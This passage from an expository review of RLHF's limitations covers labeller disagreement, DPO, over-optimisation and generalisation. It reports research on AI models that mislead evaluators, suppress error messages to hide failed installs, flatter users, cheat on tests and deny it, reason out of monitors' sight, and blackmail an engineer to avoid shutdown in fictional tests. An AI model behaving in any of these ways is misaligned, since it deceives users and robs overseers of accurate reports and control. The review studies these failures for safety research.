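| Stiennon and colleagues: better of two summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| Same | Researchers with labellers | 77% | 0.54 |
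| Ouyang and colleagues: answers to instructions | Labellers with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |

Agreement among researchers was almost the same in the first two projects, but agreement between researchers and labellers roughly doubled or tripled. Stiennon's team had given its labellers detailed instructions, regular contact and feedback. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but good management seems able to get labellers to agree with researchers about as often as researchers agree with each other. Much of the remaining disagreement is probably a matter of taste.

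Labellers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Hosking and colleagues found that people rating language models favour assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. Labellers who share this preference will agree with each other more often.

### What the answers leave undetermined

All of this assumes people have a preference before they are asked. Psychologists have found that people often form one while answering, and that it depends on how the question is asked. Bansal and colleagues found that preferences inferred from ratings differ significantly from those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI judges. Clips a labeller saw earlier can shift later judgements, and the beginning and end of a clip can affect a judgement more than the middle.

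Such effects are worse than random error because they do not cancel out as the dataset grows, and no value of β describes them. Much of the research also misses them, because many studies test new algorithms on simulated labellers that choose according to a formula, often the same one the algorithm is based on. These results show that a method works if people follow the formula. This is probably the biggest reason for caution about the robotics literature, including the results on query selection.

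Even perfectly stable preferences can fail to determine the reward. For example, a delivery robot's trip might end when it reaches the door, while labellers compare ten-second clips of it. Adding two points per second to the reward raises every clip's total by the same amount, so the comparisons fit the old and new rewards equally well. But if the robot lost a point per second under the old reward, it would hurry to the door, whereas under the new reward it gains a point per second and may do best by never arriving. This problem largely does not affect chatbots, because each answer gets a single score and adding a constant to all scores does not change how the answers compare.

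Knox and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the assumption that people judge a clip by the reward earned in it. A clip of the robot rolling towards the door and a clip of it rolling away may have earned the same reward so far, but nearly everyone will prefer the first. They suggest that people instead judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. They proved that this makes the reward identifiable, and in experiments it brought the learned behaviour closer to what people wanted. However, computing regret requires the optimal policy, which nobody knows at the start.

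Reward models can also learn to reward features that merely correlate with approval. Tien and colleagues found that models trained on comparisons are prone to this because each label contains so little information. One remedy is to ask people for the reasons behind their choices. Guan and colleagues had labellers mark the parts of an image that mattered to their choice, then randomly altered everything else and trained the model to keep its prediction the same. This works only when people know why they made a choice and can point to the reason.

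### The reward model in language models

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), by Shreyas Chaudhari and colleagues, covers only language models, so it is narrower than the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues and closer to how chatbots work. It concentrates on the reward model, and the weaknesses it examines are wrong generalisation, misspecification and sparse feedback. *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in September 2025.

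A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber any set of labels, so almost every score that a reward model gives during training is an extrapolation. More varied labels can help with this generalisation problem, but they cannot fix misspecification, in which the assumed link between rewards and choices is wrong. For instance, the formula may assume one set of preferences when the labellers have several.

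Feedback is sparse because the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. If an answer has nineteen sound sentences and one invented fact, the policy receives a single low number and no indication of which sentence caused it. This is usually less of a problem in robotics, where the reward is a sum over many small steps, so a reward model can learn that a particular movement tends to appear in the clips people like. Chan and colleagues spread a chatbot's score over the tokens of its answer, using the weights that the reward model places on each token. This gives the policy more detailed feedback but cannot correct a wrong score.

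### Training without a reward model

Text generation is simpler than robotics in that adding a word to a text has a completely predictable result, whereas a robot has to discover what its actions do. Researchers can therefore treat a whole answer as one action with one reward, which lets them train a language model without a reward model or a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known way of doing so. It starts from the fact that the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Here β is again the weight on the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

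r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, what remains is the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x) ) )

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the reward model's loss from ordinary RLHF, with the policy's own probabilities standing in for the rewards. Before training, the policy equals the starting model, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has made the policy 20 times as likely to write the short egg answer and half as likely to write the padded one. The implied reward gap is 0.1 × (3.00 + 0.69) = 0.37, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the short answer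 is 59%, and the loss has fallen to 0.53.

With DPO, developers no longer have to train a second large model, generate answers during training or tune an unstable reinforcement learning algorithm. There is also no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, although the policy can still over-optimise.

DPO still has the problems that come from the labels. It aims for the same ideal policy as ordinary RLHF, so it also loses minority preferences. Labellers who miss errors or like confident answers pass those habits directly to the policy, which can also learn to write shorter answers when people wanted less padding.

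DPO can make overfitting to one-sided labels worse. When every label for a pair of responses favours A over B, the loss keeps falling as the implied reward gap grows, so the optimum gives B a probability of zero however strong the KL penalty is meant to be. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in reward models, where very lopsided labels can drive fitted rewards towards infinity, and proposed smoothing the labels to prevent it. But with a reward model, developers can stop the fitting early and still apply the KL penalty in a separate step.

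*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a 2024 survey by Winata and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025, treats both RLHF and DPO as forms of preference tuning. It covers systems that produce speech and images as well as text, and it separates online methods, which use fresh outputs from the current policy, from offline ones, which use a fixed dataset. Standard DPO is offline, so it lacks the continuing feedback that Christiano and colleagues found necessary in 2017. Developers can restore that feedback by running DPO in rounds and collecting new comparisons before each new round, but this makes the process more complicated.

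RLHF remained central in later surveys despite the introduction of DPO. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still treats RLHF as the main subject. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists DPO among the advanced strategies but calls RLHF dominant for alignment. It names reward hacking, the amount of computation required and the collection of feedback at scale as persistent challenges. Of these, DPO clearly reduces only the computation required.

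## How the listed limitations fared in later evidence

### Misled evaluators

In 2023 Casper and colleagues argued that RLHF rewards a model for fooling people, but they had little direct evidence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for such evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models with RLHF and hired people to judge outputs from before and after training, using tasks for which the team already knew the correct answers.

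In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelance evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The team ran this training twice, once with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots, and once with a reward model fitted to people's earlier verdicts on similar arguments. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to evaluate each one and could run their own tests. Training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

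| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, and wrong programs became harder to read while still passing the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people much less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem.

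Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The code had cut the passages so short that, in 86–88% of cases, the policy could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the passage. Training could therefore reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being correct, and when Chandna and colleagues repeated it, the policy came to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model could not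 learn to answer correctly, but it probably does not explain all of the original result.

In a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen's team answered that many companies cut long inputs and that real evaluators have no time to read long passages either. The second point is fair for the reward model but doesn't justify withholding the passage from the policy. The critique also has gaps, since Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, which is the stronger half of the original study, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if that accounted for most of the effect.

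According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. It began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

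OpenAI had trained the model partly on approval and then relied on approval to test it, so the test was unlikely to reveal the fault. Casper and colleagues had warned of this weakness in how developers evaluate reward models. But the approval ratings came from users rather than paid labellers, and another reward had been limiting the flattery. The episode is therefore good evidence that optimising for approval is risky, but weak evidence about carefully collected comparisons. The incentive to mislead looks as fundamental as the survey claimed, but its strength in a well-run RLHF pipeline has not yet been measured.

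### What evaluators cannot see

Casper and colleagues treated missing information as a tractable problem. For example, a second camera could have exposed the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Lang and colleagues analysed the problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), assuming that people who see only part of what happened form a belief about the rest and judge the average value of what they believe happened.

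In one of their examples, an agent installs software while its supervisor sees only a log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 3, a failed one −5 because it breaks something, and leaving the machine alone 0. If the installation works half the time, trying is worth −1 on average, so the agent should not try. But the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. Success still shows in the log, but failure leaves it empty, just as if the agent had done nothing.

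If the supervisor thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, an empty log is worth 0.2 × (−5) = −1 to them. Trying with the errors hidden then appears to be worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1, while leaving the machine alone appears to be worth −1. RLHF would therefore train the agent to try, and to hide its failures, even though the supervisor is suspicious of empty logs and nobody rewarded concealment as such.

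Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite fault, overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real performance to make its good work more visible, for instance by writing needlessly detailed logs. They proved that if events fully determine what people observe, a policy that looks best to them but is not the best must show at least one of these faults compared with the best policy.

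The label "tractable" still fits cases where showing people more would help them judge, but it fits less well when an agent takes thousands of steps. Developers who know what people infer from each observation can correct the feedback accordingly, and in some cases the corrected feedback determines the true reward up to a constant. In other cases, several different rewards remain possible however much feedback people give. These proofs assume that developers cannot show people more. Chandna and colleagues' rerun suggests how much that can help, since accuracy rose well above chance only when the policy and the reward model had the whole passage. With thousands of steps, though, even careful people may be unable to judge the complete record, and the survey called the difficulty of judging hard tasks fundamental.

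Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks in July 2026, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, which is one reason Anthropic's team wants to monitor models' internal activity directly. These findings show that the conditions in Lang's theory are common in current systems, but they don't show that RLHF taught the models to conceal anything, because developers trained them with a mixture of methods.

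### Conflicting preferences

The survey's example of labellers who overlook the merit of option B is a case of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call hidden context, which is information that affects people's choices but is unavailable to the reward model. It can be a fact that only some labellers noticed, or who the labeller is. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), they found that standard training on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the alternatives.

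Suppose a medical question has three candidate answers, with no warning, one warning or two. Of the labellers, 60% prefer fewer warnings, and the other 40% like one warning best, then two, then none. The answer with no warning wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the others, so it averages 60%. The answer with one warning wins only 40% against no warning but 100% against two, so it averages 70%. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons will therefore score one warning highest, although most labellers prefer none. Without the two-warning answer in the dataset, the answer with no warning would have scored highest. Nobody chose this voting rule, under which the winner can depend on which losing answers are in the dataset.

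The proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range may mean that labellers are applying different standards. The team tried this on Anthropic's public comparisons, in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The team then scored pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response in about 25% of pairs. Ranking responses by the low end of the predicted range cut this to about 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

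That is a useful safety gain, though the experiment tested reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. Ranking by the low end is also a political choice, because it gives most weight to whoever objects most strongly. This is sensible for instructions on making weapons, but less obviously so for a joke or a political opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues can detect disagreement and make the rule for handling it explicit, but someone still has to pick the rule. Casper and colleagues' view that one reward function cannot represent a whole society has held up. OpenAI conceded much the same about its product in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), saying that with 500 million weekly users, no single default could suit everyone.

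### Over-optimised rewards

Theory had told researchers to expect reward hacking but not how soon it would set in. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and called its scores the gold reward. It labelled comparisons, smaller "proxy" reward models learned from those labels, and policies then trained against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising during training. The gold score rose and then fell, close to the curve

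R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, the peak comes at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. By d = 12.2, a divergence of about 148, the policy is back to the quality it started with, while the proxy may still report steady progress.

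Larger proxy reward models and more data delayed the decline. A KL penalty did no better than stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues could not find as clean a rule for the amount of data as for the size of the reward model, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still notes. The gold reward also came from a model, so the study leaves out the errors that real people make.

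Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO, which has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise with DPO and two related methods, using GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and Gao's formula fitted the results well. Correcting for the methods' bias towards long answers did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. The policy must be overfitting the comparisons themselves, so this is evidence about learning from comparisons in general.

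Better tests of reward models might help developers stop in time. The first widely used test, RewardBench, had become misleading by late 2024. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder replacement from new human prompts. It has 1,865 cases, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), most of which require the reward model to pick one good response from four. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and Malik and colleagues report that its scores track later performance closely. Casper and colleagues had listed evaluation as a tractable problem, and the new test looks like ordinary progress on it, although a benchmark can quickly stop being informative, as the original did.

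In mathematics and programming, developers increasingly dropped the learned reward. The policy writes several solutions, and a program checks each final answer against the known one or runs the code through tests. A solution scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, and a common algorithm makes the two above-average attempts more likely and the six below-average ones less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its R1 model in January 2025, and said it had avoided learned reward models partly because they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

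Automatic checks aren't susceptible to flattery, but they can be incomplete. In Wen's programming experiment, the reward was a pair of tests, and the policy learned to pass simple tests with wrong programs. Current agents do similar things. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated afterwards.

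In December, the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public record of its safety tests. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Differences this large suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. However, Gray Swan tests finished models, so its figures do not separate the effects of human feedback, automatic checks and other training.

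Reward hacking has persisted in methods that do not use a learned reward model. Casper and colleagues were right that better labels alone would not remove it, but later evidence suggests that it is a problem of optimising any imperfect measure, not just of RLHF.

### Generalisation and variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separated the effects of RLHF from those of the training on example answers that usually precedes it. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and to follow instructions, then tested them on similar material and on unfamiliar material such as news articles. RLHF generalised better than training on examples alone, and its advantage tended to grow as the test material became less familiar. It also made outputs much less varied, especially across repeated answers to the same prompt.

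This is among the most direct evidence on RLHF itself, and it is more favourable than the survey's entry on wrong generalisation suggests. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) offer some theoretical support in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They proved that the gap between performance in training and on new data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so four times the data halves the bound. But they assume that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the data cover those features well, which is not true in the hard cases.

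Whether human feedback reduces variety turned out to depend on how variety is measured. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only outputs good enough to use, and found that models trained on preferences offered more variety of meaning than models without such training, because more of their outputs were usable. Their wording and sentence structure were still more uniform. Training on automatic checks can also narrow outputs, a problem that *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines, so human feedback is not the only cause. Casper and colleagues called the loss of variety "tractable", which seems about right, provided developers first decide what sort of variety they want.

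Generalisation looks worse when the task changes more radically. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in fictional tests. Nearly all of the models' training to be helpful, honest and harmless had used ordinary conversational RLHF data, with no examples of tool use. This had been enough for chatbots but not for autonomous agents. The team considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but misbehaviour kept falling during further reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training data had failed to cover these situations. The two results are compatible because Kirk's models only had to move from one kind of text to another.

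Anthropic's attempted fixes are weaker evidence about RLHF, because most of them used other methods. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like the tests. This cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, and choosing the examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3%. The most efficient dataset was less like the tests and consisted of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. It matched the best result from the test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

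Kutasov's team does not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's overall judgement of training that combines RLHF with several other methods, so it cannot show which method is responsible. It does suggest that replacing or supplementing RLHF has not yet solved wrong generalisation.
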